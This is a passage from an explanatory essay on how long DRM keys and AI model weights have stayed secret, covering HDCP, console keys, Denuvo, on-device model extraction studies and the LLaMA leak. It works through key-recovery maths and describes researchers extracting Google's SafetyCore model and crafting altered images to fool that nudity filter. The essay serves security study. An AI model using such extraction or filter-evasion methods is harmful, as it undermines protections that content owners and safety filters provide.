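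The sums match because every private vector comes from one master secret, a 40 × 40 table of numbers, *S*. If *v* is a device's public vector, its private vector is *u* = *Sv*, the sum of the columns of *S* that *v* marks with a 1. The table is symmetric, meaning its first row equals its first column and so on, so both devices get the same sum.

A toy version with vectors of three entries shows the weakness. All arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Let the rows of *S* be (2, 5, 1), (5, 3, 7) and (1, 7, 4). The authority issues keys to three devices:

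| Device | Public vector | Private vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | (7, 8, 8) |
| B | 101 | (3, 1, 5) |
| C | 011 | (6, 10, 0) |

A's private vector is the sum of the first two columns, (2 + 5, 5 + 3, 1 + 7) = (7, 8, 8). When A meets B, A adds its first and third numbers and gets 7 + 8 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. B adds its first and second numbers and gets 3 + 1 = 4, the same result.

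An attacker who has taken all three private vectors doesn't know the columns of *S*, but can call them *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ and write down what the keys reveal:

*c*₁ + *c*₂ = (7, 8, 8)

*c*₁ + *c*₃ = (3, 1, 5)

*c*₂ + *c*₃ = (6, 10, 0)

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives 2*c*₁ = (4, −1, 13), which is (4, 10, 2) modulo 11, so *c*₁ = (2, 5, 1). Subtracting this from the first two equations gives *c*₂ = (5, 3, 7) and *c*₃ = (1, 7, 4), and the attacker has the whole master secret. Eleven different symmetric tables would fit the keys of A and B alone, and the third key narrows these to one.

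The real system has forty columns, so the attacker needs forty keys, and solving the equations then takes seconds. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues presented this attack in November 2001 in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*. The specification didn't include the authority's method for generating keys, but they proved that any method that makes the sums match must amount to such a table. The forty public vectors have to differ enough for the equations to have a single solution. In their simulations, a random set of forty met this condition 29.5% of the time, and a set of fifty contained a suitable forty in 99.9% of cases. Devices reveal their public vectors to anyone who asks, so an attacker can check that a set is suitable before opening any of the devices.

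Each HDCP device had its own key, as security engineers would advise, but each key also revealed a fortieth of the master secret behind all the others. An attacker could take the keys from forty devices or forty video programs. A manufacturer could buy them, since the licence offered 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, or $64 for forty at that rate. Whoever has the master secret can compute a private vector for any of the 138 billion possible public vectors. Cancelling keys is then useless, because the attacker can always make a new one that hasn't been cancelled.

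Like Crosby and colleagues, the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson found a weakness in HDCP. In August 2001 he told IT World Canada (2001) that an experienced IT person could recover the master key in about two weeks, but he withheld the details for fear of prosecution under the DMCA. An Intel spokesman responded that several people had claimed to break HDCP but none of the claims had held up, according to a news report quoted in downes.ca's *Video Crypto Standard Cracked?* (2001). Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* noted that nearly five years later Hollywood was still relying on HDCP as though nothing had happened. In April 2006 Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* (2006) called a full break only a matter of time.

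The master key appeared on Pastebin, a site for sharing text, in September 2010. News broke on the 14th, and two days later Intel confirmed that the key was genuine. Nobody has established who posted it. Intel believed that someone had calculated it from devices rather than leaked it from inside. This was feasible, because researchers at Stony Brook University reported in January 2011 that they had recovered the key from 41 monitors.

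HDCP's master secret stayed unpublished for those ten years because there was little reason to publish it, not because HDCP was well designed. From 2001 at the latest, any licensed manufacturer could have computed the secret in an afternoon, and perhaps one did. But HDCP protects uncompressed video, which takes up a lot of storage and which a pirate would have to compress again. By 2007 it was easier to copy the film straight from the disc.

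The master key could not be replaced without replacing the protocol. HDCP 2, released in 2008, is a new design that uses standard encryption. It needed a repair in 2012 after a researcher found a flaw in version 2.1. Manufacturers went on supporting the old version as well, because people still owned televisions that used it. In November 2015 the Chinese company LegendSky began selling a box that let older equipment play films protected by version 2.2. The licensing authority and Warner Bros sued. LegendSky replied that its box didn't remove the protection but only converted it to the earlier version, whose master key had by then been public for five years. The parties settled in May 2016.

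## Why did some copy protection last longer?

A disc can't take a new key once the factory has pressed it, but a pay-TV operator sends its customers a continuous signal and can include a repair in it. Console makers, streaming services and game publishers can also send repairs to most of their customers over the internet. These systems show how much time owners gain when they can change the protection after someone breaks it.

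### Pay-TV: repairs by broadcast

By the early 1990s, satellite subscribers had a set-top box that unscrambled the picture and a smartcard that supplied the box with keys. The card combined control messages in the broadcast with a master key on its chip to compute a new picture key about twice a second. The designers put the secrets in the card because operators could replace it cheaply, while boxes were expensive.

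Pirates read the secrets out of the cards with fine probes. According to Anderson's *Copyright and DRM*, clones went on sale within months of each new card. In one case, someone restored the deleted files on a second-hand PC and found an operator's entire subscriber system, including the master keys, without having to open a card. A replacement card cost several dollars and most subscriptions brought in less than $20 a month, so operators didn't want to issue new cards more than once a year. If they replaced cards yearly and clones took three months to appear, pirates had working cards for nine months of each year.

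By mid-1995 Sky, Britain's main satellite broadcaster, was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards. Most came by mail order from Dublin, because the industry had lost a lawsuit against a pirate in Ireland. The loss was fairly modest given how much of the time pirates knew the system's secrets, because they had to make and post a card for every viewer, and the operator might disable it the next day. A copied film can be distributed without posting anything to each viewer, and it can't be disabled afterward.

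Operators bought clones and looked for any difference from the real card that they could use to disable them. One type of control message contained a small program for the card to run. The operator could use it to make the next picture key depend on a calculation that came out differently on a clone, even if the only difference was in timing, without paying customers noticing. Operators also learned to build features into their cards and leave them unused until they needed a new countermeasure. Operators benefited from waiting before using one, because a successful pirate would drive his competitors out of business and then lose his customers' trust when their cards stopped working. But a pirate left alone for too long could earn enough to become a lasting problem.

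Custom chips eventually made the cards much harder to copy. Manufacturers built secret algorithms into the card's circuits, so an attacker had to trace thousands of logic gates, which only a handful of laboratories could do. The industry hired many of these laboratories as consultants and watched the rest. It also took the main commercial pirates to court. Chris Cary, who sold forged Sky cards through an Irish company, had paid a Canadian firm $105,000 to reverse-engineer the design. Sky placed a spy in his Dublin sales office and brought a private prosecution against him. After he escaped from an open prison, Sky's detectives found him in New Zealand.

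These measures reduced piracy, but they did not keep every secret. The cipher for digital television, which manufacturers could see only under a confidentiality agreement, leaked in 2002. The leak did little damage because the keys kept changing. Researchers found an attack in 2011, but it was barely practical. A model developer could use laboratories and lawsuits as the television industry did, but could not rely on changing keys.

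### PlayStation 3: a key that never left Sony

A games console runs only software that carries the console maker's digital signature. The maker computes the signature with a private key, and the console checks it with a matching public key, which can't produce new signatures. Sony therefore didn't need to put its private key in the PlayStation 3, launched in November 2006, but attackers worked out the key from the signatures.

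In the signature scheme that Sony used, ECDSA, the signer reduces a program to a number *h* and picks a random number *k*. A signature consists of a number *r*, which depends only on *k*, and a number *s*:

*s* = (*h* + *rd*) / *k*

Here *d* is the private key, and all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Sony's mistake was to use the same *k* every time. Two signatures then share the same *r*, and subtracting one equation from the other removes the private key:

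*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

With *k* known, the first equation gives *d* = (*s*₁*k* − *h*₁) / *r*.

For a small example modulo 11, suppose two programs have *h*₁ = 4 and *h*₂ = 1, and their signatures are *s*₁ = 2 and *s*₂ = 1, both with *r* = 5. Then *k* = 3/1 = 3, and *d* = (6 − 4)/5 = 2/5. Dividing by 5 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 9, since 5 × 9 = 45 leaves a remainder of 1. So *d* = 2 × 9 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. Putting *k* and *d* back into the formula reproduces both signatures.

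A group called fail0verflow explained the error at a hackers' conference in late December 2010, as Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail* (2010) reported. Four days later George Hotz published the console's root key, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011). Anyone could then sign software that the console would accept as Sony's. An earlier attack had already let pirated games run on it.

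SiliconANGLE blames Sony for provoking the hackers with an update in early 2010 that removed the option of installing Linux, which had been the permitted way for owners to run their own programs. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Hotz had announced a partial break of the console before the update.

Other PlayStation 3 keys lasted longer. One group of hackers found a key called LV0 and meant to keep it secret. It leaked to another group, which planned to charge for modified system software, and in 2012 the finders published it to spoil that business. According to Firstpost, they said that otherwise the key "would never have seen the light of day". In September 2026 hackers extracted the key for a program that runs even earlier when the console starts. *PlayStation 3 держалась 20 лет, но всё же пала* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the processor sometimes failed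 to erase fragments of secret data after a security operation. The console's secrets therefore lasted about four, about six and almost twenty years.

### Xbox One: twelve years

Microsoft launched the Xbox One in 2013. Nearly six years later, hackers still had not found a way to run pirated games on it, according to *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019), a talk by one of the console's engineers.

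The Xbox One's copy protection lasted longer in large part because Microsoft could replace nearly every layer of the console's software, and the keys changed between versions. Breaking one version therefore did not let an attacker decrypt later updates or games, according to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a summary of a conference talk. In 2024 two researchers released Collateral Damage, an attack that started from an app called Game Script. De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* reports that the attack gave them control of the part of the system that runs apps but didn't allow piracy. Microsoft fixed the flaw and removed the app from its store, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

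The *boot ROM*, the first code to run when the console starts, was the one part Microsoft couldn't replace, because the factory builds it permanently into the chip. It has only about 19 kilobytes of program code, and its designers added random delays so that an attacker could not easily time an interruption. In early 2026 the researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed how to break it by briefly cutting the chip's voltage twice. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, the first cut makes the chip skip the instructions that switch on its memory protection. The second disturbs a copying operation, so that the chip jumps to code the attacker has supplied.

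Each cut works about once in 100 tries, so both work together about once in 10,000. At one try per second, an attack would succeed in under three hours on average, but finding the right timing took millions of restarts. A successful attacker can decrypt all the system software and run anything on the console. No update can repair the early consoles that have the flaw.

TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls the attack impractical for widespread use. That helps protect game sales, because every player who wants pirated copies needs a modified console. It would do much less to protect model weights stored on the console, because an attacker would need to open only one. The console's design was also not the only reason it lasted twelve years. Owners could switch on a developer mode and run their own programs, so hobbyists had less reason to attack it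 than to attack the PlayStation 3. Many players also preferred the rival PlayStation 4.

Sony's current console has not done as well. In November 2021, a year after the PlayStation 5 went on sale, fail0verflow said it had obtained root keys that decrypt the system software, according to The Verge's *A pair of PS5 hacks could be the first steps towards jailbreaking* (2021). The group didn't publish them. On 31 December 2025, other hackers reportedly posted the console's boot ROM keys, which may or may not be the same ones. Researchers can use these to decrypt and study the start-up code, but the keys alone don't let anyone play pirated games. Sony can change them only by making new chips, according to IBTimes UK's *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak* (2026).

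Sony can still update the rest of the software. Campbell (2026) reports in *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* that a video in October 2026 appeared to show that the newest version had been broken. Antipov (2026) reports in *PS5 снова взломали. Последняя прошивка продержалась меньше трёх недель* that this version had lasted less than three weeks, though hackers could not yet extract protected game files.

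### Streaming: a server that can refuse

A streaming app receives its films in encrypted form and asks a licence server for each key. It presents a certificate to show what kind of device it is running on. If the server accepts the certificate, it sends the film's key in a form that only that device can open. The main systems of this kind are Google's Widevine and Microsoft's PlayReady. Because the server decides at each request whether to send a key, its operator can block a compromised device without changing anything already distributed.

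PlayReady and Widevine each have a software level (SL2000 and L3, respectively), which hides the device's secrets in ordinary program code, and a hardware level (SL3000 and L1), which keeps them in a protected part of the processor. Services usually reserve their best picture quality for devices that use the hardware level. In January 2019 the researcher David Buchanan announced that he had broken Widevine's software level after a few evenings' work.

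Certificates for PlayReady's hardware level, SL3000, have leaked too. Someone posted them on GitHub in the summer of 2025, along with certificates for the software level. Red Hot Cyber reports that Microsoft had the SL3000 certificates taken down, which confirmed that they were genuine. Nobody has established where they came from, so the leak doesn't show that an attacker broke the hardware protection; a manufacturer may have been careless.

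In practice, revocation can be slow. Security Explorations, a research firm that had obtained PlayReady secrets before, wrote in August 2025 that Microsoft had taken nearly two years to revoke an earlier compromised identity. The firm had also created a fake identity through the system's activation process. It found that keys shared by many copies of the software had not changed in a Windows version from July 2025. Microsoft has not explained the delay, but revoking a certificate that covers a whole model of television would cut off every honest owner, as it would have with the disc players.

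Updating the servers also takes time. Axinom, a company that supplies PlayReady licence servers, says in its *PlayReady API* release notes that Microsoft released a mandatory update for these servers on 4 September 2025 and gave its partners six months to install it. Axinom's own version followed 75 days later. Meanwhile, a pirate with one certificate that servers still accept can keep decrypting and sharing films.

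### Denuvo: what is a delay worth?

Makers of PC games sell to people who control the whole machine, so they have less to work with than Microsoft had on the Xbox. Since 2014 many have bought Denuvo, a program that scatters checks through a game's code and ties each copy to the buyer's computer. A cracker traditionally had to find and remove the checks in every game separately. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* describes how the time this took went up and down:

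| Period | Typical time until a crack |
|---|---|
| 2014 launch | about a month |
| 2016 version | up to about a year and a half |
| 2017 | often the day of release |
| From 2018 | weeks or months |
| 2020 to 2025 | most games stayed uncracked |
| Early 2026 | hours for several major games, by a bypass |

Apparently only two people were cracking new versions between 2020 and 2025, one after the other. The long delays in those years may therefore be due as much to a shortage of crackers as to better protection.

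William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated what such delays were worth in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*. According to heise online's *Games*, he studied 86 protected games released between September 2014 and the end of 2022 on Steam, the main online shop for PC games. Publishers rarely disclose sales, so he estimated them from the numbers of user reviews and players. He then compared the weekly revenue of games after a crack with that of similar games not yet cracked.

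Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its revenue, and a crack after six weeks cost about 5%. If the protection lasted twelve weeks, the loss was close to zero, because most sales had already happened. Volckmann concluded that publishers had little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, especially since many players dislike it.

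The comparison works only if the date of a crack is unrelated to how well the game would have sold anyway. If crackers went for the biggest hits first, the early cracks would fall on games with unusual sales. Volckmann found that price, popularity and genre didn't predict which games were cracked quickly, and that among the games that interested crackers, the timing looked random, as TechSpot explains. With 86 games he could easily have missed a weak pattern, and review counts are a rough measure of sales. But the decline from 20% to almost nothing matches what Independent Security Evaluators had argued about films. The decline is weak evidence about misuse of a leaked model, because the people who might misuse it don't lose interest when sales slow down.

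Crack times then fell sharply. In December 2025 the group MKDev demonstrated a bypass that uses a *hypervisor*, a program that runs beneath the operating system. When Denuvo queries the processor about the machine, the hypervisor intercepts the query and returns the result that a legitimate copy would get. The method leaves the game almost unchanged, so it can be adapted to other games with far less work. The protection on *Resident Evil Requiem*, released in February 2026, lasted about an hour. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* reports that pirates who used to wait weeks could now play within hours.

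A bypass still leaves some work for each user. Early versions made players switch off important Windows security features, and a flaw in the hypervisor could give an intruder complete control of the computer. A full crack avoids these drawbacks, and cracks have also become quicker to make. A cracker known as voices38 removed Denuvo from *Resident Evil Requiem* in under 40 days and said that new tools had cut the work to about two weeks (Ganesan, 2026, *Resident Evil Requiem Denuvo Protection Fully Cracked Weeks After Release*). *Denuvo may have reached the end* (Maruccia) reports that later that year every known Denuvo game had a crack or a bypass, except for a few virtual-reality titles.

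Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, promised updated protection that would not have to run beneath Windows. One of the bypass developers doubted that Denuvo could reliably detect a program running below it, though it might detect that some instructions take longer than they should. The company also went to court, as the pay-TV operators had. In September 2026 it sued voices38 over cracks for 26 games (VGC, *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026). Ten days later the group behind the bypasses had reportedly disbanded, and one member cited legal action as a concern (TweakTown, *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38*, 2026). The group's published methods remain available to others.

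### The cases side by side

The table includes the disc and cable systems. A dash means the date is unknown or nobody is known to have published the secret.

| Secret | Launch | First known break | Public | Shared or unique? | Renewable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD (CSS) | 1996 | by September 1999 | October 1999 | shared by all players of a model | barely |
| HD DVD and Blu-ray (AACS, version 1) | April 2006 | December 2006 | February 2007 | unique player keys, shared processing keys | yes, for new discs |
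| HDCP 1 master secret | 2000 | 2001, method described | September 2010 | unique device keys, one shared master | no |
| Pay-TV cards of the 1990s | each new issue | within months | clones within months | shared master key | yes, by broadcast or new card |
| Digital TV cipher | mid-1990s | by 2002 | 2002 | shared | only with new boxes |
| PlayStation 2 security chip | 2000 | 2026 | 2026 | shared by early models | no |
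| PlayStation 3 signing key | November 2006 | December 2010 | January 2011 | shared | partly |
| PlayStation 3 LV0 key | November 2006 | – | 2012 | shared | partly |
| PlayStation 3 first-loader key | November 2006 | September 2026 | – | shared | no |
| Xbox One boot ROM | November 2013 | early 2026 | early 2026 | shared by early models | no, but the layers above it are |
| PlayStation 5 boot ROM keys | November 2020 | perhaps 2021 | December 2025 | shared | only with new chips |
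| Widevine software level | 2010s | by January 2019 | – | varies | yes |
| PlayReady hardware certificates | 2010s | – | summer 2025 | varies | yes, at the server |
| Denuvo | 2014, then each new game | a month in 2014, hours in 2026 | same day as the break | separate work for each game until the bypass | yes, by update |

Averaging these times would be a mistake because the table collects famous cases, and a system usually becomes famous when somebody breaks it. Grimes's three conspiracies had the same bias.

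Systems that are still unbroken have no end date, and leaving them out makes protection look weaker than it is. Suppose five of ten systems break after one, two, three, four and five years, and the other five are still intact after ten. The broken ones lasted three years on average, but the ten systems together provided 15 + 50 = 65 years of protection with five breaks, or one break per 13 years of protection. This assumes a constant risk, which is doubtful when attackers learn from each other. A table of break dates drawn up in 2019 would have had to leave out the Xbox One, the best performer among the recent consoles.

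Protection can also look stronger than it is when few people have a reason to break it. *The original PlayStation 2 security chip has been reverse engineered* (James, 2026) describes the break of a chip that had kept its contents secret for more than 25 years. But players had been getting around the chip with add-on chips since the console's early years, so few people needed to read it. The virtual-reality games that still lacked a Denuvo crack in 2026 may be a similar case, since the bypass developers were still looking for working copies. A major game on its release day is a better guide than either case to how long a model that many people want would stay secret.

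## How are models and keys taken out of apps and devices?

Film studios and console makers worked hard to hide their keys, but app developers often ship a model as an ordinary file that an attacker only has to find. If the developer has encrypted the file, the attacker can wait until the app decrypts it and then copy it from memory. Some developers turn the model into machine code, which an attacker must translate back into a model. An attacker who can't read the memory can still learn about the model by measuring the chip's power use or timing while the model runs.

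### Reading the installed file

An app's installation package is a compressed archive, and any bundled models are usually separate files inside it. To extract them, an attacker needs a copy of the app from the app store and free software to unpack it. They need a phone only if the app downloads its model after installation.

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun and colleagues (2020) searched 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. To see which models were encrypted, they measured each file's entropy, or how unpredictable its bytes are, on a scale from 0 to 8. Encryption makes a file look random, so encrypted models scored very close to 8, while unencrypted ones typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. By this test, 602 apps (41%) left their models unprotected. The search software missed 30 of 219 apps known to contain a model, so the real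 number of apps with models was probably higher than 1,468.

In *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) found no improvement when they ran the same software on about 210,000 Android packages dating from 2020 onwards. Of the 16,500 models it found, 48.81% were readable, and that share rose over the four years covered. The researchers suspect that developers lack suitable tools, since most protection software works only with one vendor's format or with TensorFlow, Google's framework, which accounted for about 7% of the models.

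Many of the 16,500 files were duplicates. Only 33.83% of the roughly 3,000 distinct models were readable, so the readable ones tended to appear in more apps. One likely reason is that developers reuse free models. Huang and colleagues describe attacks that work because many models in apps closely resemble models in Google's public library. The owners of those apps may have had little to hide, so these percentages probably overstate how many secrets were exposed.

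### Copying the model from memory

To get around encryption, an attacker installs the app on a phone they fully control, makes the app use its model, and copies the decrypted model from memory. They must be able to start the right feature and recognise the model among the other data there.

Sun and colleagues deliberately used simple methods to show what a competent but not especially skilled attacker could do. They report extracting models from 66% of the apps that used protection, including some whose developers had encrypted the model several times or encrypted the code as well. The team obtained 18 distinct models, which appeared in 347 apps, or 43% of those with protected models by their count. The 66% therefore presumably covers only the apps they ran.

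Most of the 18 were commercial models for tasks such as recognising faces or reading bank cards. Companies like SenseTime license the same model to many app makers, so one extraction can expose a product that dozens of other firms have paid for. The supplier also depends on its least careful customer to keep the model secret, as the DVD industry depended on Xing to protect its keys.

DeMistify, an automated tool from 2024, relies on the app to decrypt the model. It finds the smallest part of the app's code that can run the model, then writes scripts that call it directly and get past checks such as licence verification. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that it got the models working in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83%. This figure may overstate how many of these models an attacker could leak, because being able to use a model doesn't necessarily mean having a separate file of weights to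 post online.

Nayan and colleagues found 27 distinct encrypted models in formats that Sun's memory tool could handle. They tried the tool on ten chosen at random and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps resisted the tool or never started their model. Others required a phone number from a particular country or an account at a local bank. The tool also had trouble identifying where a model began and ended in memory. If the tool still worked on 66% of apps, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about 1 in 50,000, so either it had clearly become less effective or these apps were harder targets. However, ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

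Tsiatsikas and colleagues repeat this finding in their May 2026 review, writing that memory and side-channel methods (described below) frequently fail on real apps. This is a fair warning about laboratory results, but it doesn't mean a valuable model is safe. A researcher testing many apps will give up on one that requires a foreign bank account, while a thief who wants that particular model can open an account or pay someone who has one. Huang and colleagues give a better reason for doubt: some developers use their own encryption and software for running models, so an attacker can't rely on existing tools.

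### Reversing compiled models

A developer can also *compile* a model, turning its operations and weights into a program in machine code. Developers do this mainly for speed, but it also removes the recognisable model file. An attacker then has to work out what each part of the program calculates and rebuild the network from that.

*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for the hardest part of this work. The software first converts the machine code into something closer to ordinary program code, and a language model identifies the operation each function performs. The software then runs the program and monitors its memory to find how the operations connect and which weights they use. Almost any input works, because these networks carry out every operation on each run, whereas an ordinary program may skip much of its code.

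The team tested 96 compiled programs made from 12 common models. Of these, 88 stored their weights at full precision. The models rebuilt from them were nearly identical to the originals, and were as accurate once the software corrected its errors. The other eight programs used *quantized* weights, which are rounded to save space. The models rebuilt from these gave the right answer as their first choice 72% of the time on average, and had it among their top five 86% of the time.

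The attacker needs the complete program and a machine to run it on, but doesn't have to know the model's design or the compiler version. Earlier tools needed more help, and some of their results were less reliable than they looked. Li and colleagues found that for one compiler, 57.9% of an earlier tool's training examples also appeared in its test data. NeuroDeX's tests used well-known models and standard compilers, so a developer could make the task harder by disguising the program. But compiling alone offers little protection, and better language models will probably make reverse engineering easier.

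Apple compiles most of its built-in models into a format for which it has published no decompiler. Agyemang and colleagues wrote a converter and used it on 855 of the compiled bundles. It turned 155 into files that Apple's standard developer tools could load and run. Many of the others were in an older format that the converter wasn't designed for.

### Measuring power and timing

A chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions and timing, known as *side channels*, depend on the calculations it performs. To measure them, an attacker needs to be close to the device or have a program running on it, and often needs a similar device to practise on. Huang and colleagues describe a method in which the attacker records the power use of published models, trains a predictor on the recordings, and applies it to an unknown model.

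*Model Extraction Attack against On-device Deep Learning with Power Side Channel* reports success rates of up to 96.7% on the Jetson Nano, a small computer, when the target belonged to a known set of models. The rate was up to 87.5% when the target might not belong to that set. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite another study in which timing measurements made a different extraction method up to 5.8 times as effective. But many of these attacks reveal only a model's architecture, and the weights are harder to measure.

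Nayan and colleagues listed 14 research projects of this kind. Only three had published their code, and the team could reproduce two of those after giving two graduate students up to a week for each project. One of the two failed on models from real apps, and the other supported only four outdated hardware designs. *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* tested such attacks on a modern commercial chip and also found practical limits. The owner of an ordinary phone has easier ways to get a model out. Side channels matter more if the model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor whose memory even the owner isn't supposed to read.

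### SafetyCore

Google added SafetyCore to Android in November 2024. It lets other apps check images for nudity and other sensitive content. When SafetyCore flags a picture in Google Messages, the app blurs it and shows a warning. The model runs on the phone so that pictures don't have to go to a server.

*Breaking SafetyCore* describes how three researchers at the French company Skyld AI took the model from a Pixel 6 phone. It was stored unencrypted among the files that the SafetyCore service had downloaded. The file's layout showed that the model took a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and produced four scores. When the researchers tested it, explicit pictures raised some of the scores above 0.5 and harmless pictures did not.

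Google had quantized the weights, storing them as whole numbers. The file also contains a scale *s* and an offset *z*, and a stored number *q* represents a weight of about *s*(*q* − *z*). For example, if *s* is 0.02 and *z* is 10, a stored 60 means 0.02 × 50 = 1. The original weight might have been 1.004, so only a little precision is lost. Free software converted the whole model back this way, and the researchers noticed no significant difference in how the converted model behaved.

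They then wrote a script of fewer than 30 lines that used the model's weights to work out which changes to a picture's pixels would increase the model's errors. The script made these changes in small steps and limited how far each pixel could change, so that people wouldn't notice. The researchers sent three harmless pictures altered this way to an Android phone, and Google Messages blurred all of them. The same method can alter an explicit picture so that the filter lets it through, although for ethical reasons they didn't illustrate this.

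Their paper says that an attacker can fully bypass the filter with any image, but three pictures are weak evidence for that. They had shrunk the pictures to the model's input size and had to save them in an uncompressed format, because JPEG compression would have removed some of the changes. An attempt to reconstruct Google's training pictures from the model failed, although having the weights makes such attacks much easier. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite tests in which the same conversion software converted 92.6% of 244 models from real apps. Attacks that used the recovered weights succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks without them.

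The phone's software dated from March 2025 and the paper came out that September, so this extraction took place four to ten months after launch. The delay mostly reflects when somebody looked, as it did with Apple's iOS 26.0 models.

### How one exposed device endangers others

The altered pictures work on other people's phones because Android devices share the same SafetyCore model. An attacker can therefore study their own phone without touching the victim's. Agyemang and colleagues saw the same effect with Apple's message filter for Indian English. Inserting invisible characters into 20 test messages changed the filter's classification of 13. The iPhone, iPad and test-device copies of the model all gave identical outputs.

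*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested existing defences against such attacks on a small network. The defences helped somewhat when the attacker knew nothing about the defended model, but failed when the attacker could first examine an identical copy on another device, because the copy also revealed how the defence worked. Only retraining the model with different settings remained effective, and doing that for every customer would be very expensive.

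Zhang and colleagues propose a way to give each user a different model using fewer resources. Their software, VeilNN, adds groups of extra units whose effects cancel out. For instance, if two new units calculate the same number and the next layer multiplies one by 3 and the other by −3, their total contribution is zero. An attacker might recognise and remove such units, so VeilNN also makes small changes to the other weights and splits, adds and merges layers. In the team's tests, VeilNN reduced the success of attacks carried from one copy to another by 49% on average and 81% at best.

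An average reduction of about half still leaves many successful attacks. VeilNN also does little to keep the model itself secret, because anyone who extracts an altered copy has a working model. It limits what an attacker learns about other copies, which matters most for models that filter content or check identities. The developer would also have to send every customer a different file, while app stores normally send the same package to everyone with the same kind of device.

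### Credentials and source code

The same methods expose a login credential built into an app, whether or not the developer has encrypted it. Agyemang and colleagues found no keys in samples of up to 64 kilobytes per file from Apple's weight files. But a key could be elsewhere in those files, and developers are more likely to leave a credential in an app's code or settings than among its weights.

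Sometimes the developer publishes the secret by accident. On 31 March 2026 the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed that Anthropic had released the full source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), version 2.1.88 contained a source map, a debugging file that links a finished program to the code its developers wrote. Anthropic had uploaded that version to npm, a public site where programmers download software. Shou posted the discovery on X, and within hours people had put copies of the code on GitHub.

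Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the leak exposed around 500,000 lines of code in about 1,900 files. Anthropic called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no credentials or sensitive customer data. The package did not contain the weights of the Claude models. However, the code showed how Claude Code instructs a model to use other software and what limits it places on the model's behaviour, which could help competitors improve their own tools. It also contained further evidence of Capybara, an unreleased model that Anthropic had already revealed a few days earlier by leaving nearly 3,000 files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement.

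Anthropic began sending takedown notices to sites with copies of the leaked code, according to Shrivastava's *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again*. But within hours a South Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had used an AI tool to rewrite the core of the program in another programming language and published the result. It is unclear whether the rewrite infringes Anthropic's copyright. Even if every direct copy disappeared, competitors could still learn from the program's design.

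The finished program was already on customers' computers, so a patient expert could have worked out much of this without the source map, but the leak saved everyone else the effort. The leak took less than a day, since Anthropic said that day that the faulty release had gone out "earlier today". A similar mistake had exposed the code of an early version in February 2025.

Frequent updates give a company many chances to make such a mistake. If each release had a 1% chance of accidentally including something secret, a company with 100 releases a year would have a 63% chance of at least one leak that year. A developer that encrypts the model in its app faces the same risk, because a single update containing the unencrypted file would expose that version's weights without anyone breaking the encryption.

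## How soon have models leaked after being shared with a limited group?

Developers sometimes give readable weights to outsiders, usually researchers or early customers who promise to keep them private. These recipients have no encryption to break, so the delay *d* is zero in the simple model of leaks.

### LLaMA: one week

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Researchers at universities, government agencies and non-profit groups could apply for a copy if they accepted a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta decided on each application separately. On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the whole set on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link led to a torrent, a download that users'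 computers supply to each other.

Shawn Presser, a programmer who posts as shawwn, started the download and saw that it would take more than 16 hours. In the files that had already arrived, he found the download link Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, at 220 megabytes a second, which is fast enough to fetch all four models in about 18 minutes at two bytes per weight. Presser publicized the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. Ninety minutes later he had put his own copy on a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, and he assumed that thousands of people got LLaMA from there. He also thought Meta could easily match the link to a name, but it is unclear whether Meta did.

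A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, thought the result combined the worst drawbacks of restricted and open release, since most of the public still had no easy access but any malicious person who looked for the model could find it.

It is also unclear how many researchers had LLaMA by then. If there were 1,000, the highest leak rate in Grimes's study of conspiracies would give an average wait of about four years, roughly 200 times the actual wait. The insiders in his study risked their careers by leaking, whereas someone with LLaMA could post it anonymously and may have felt, as Presser did, that the leak was good for the world.

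### Miqu: four months at most

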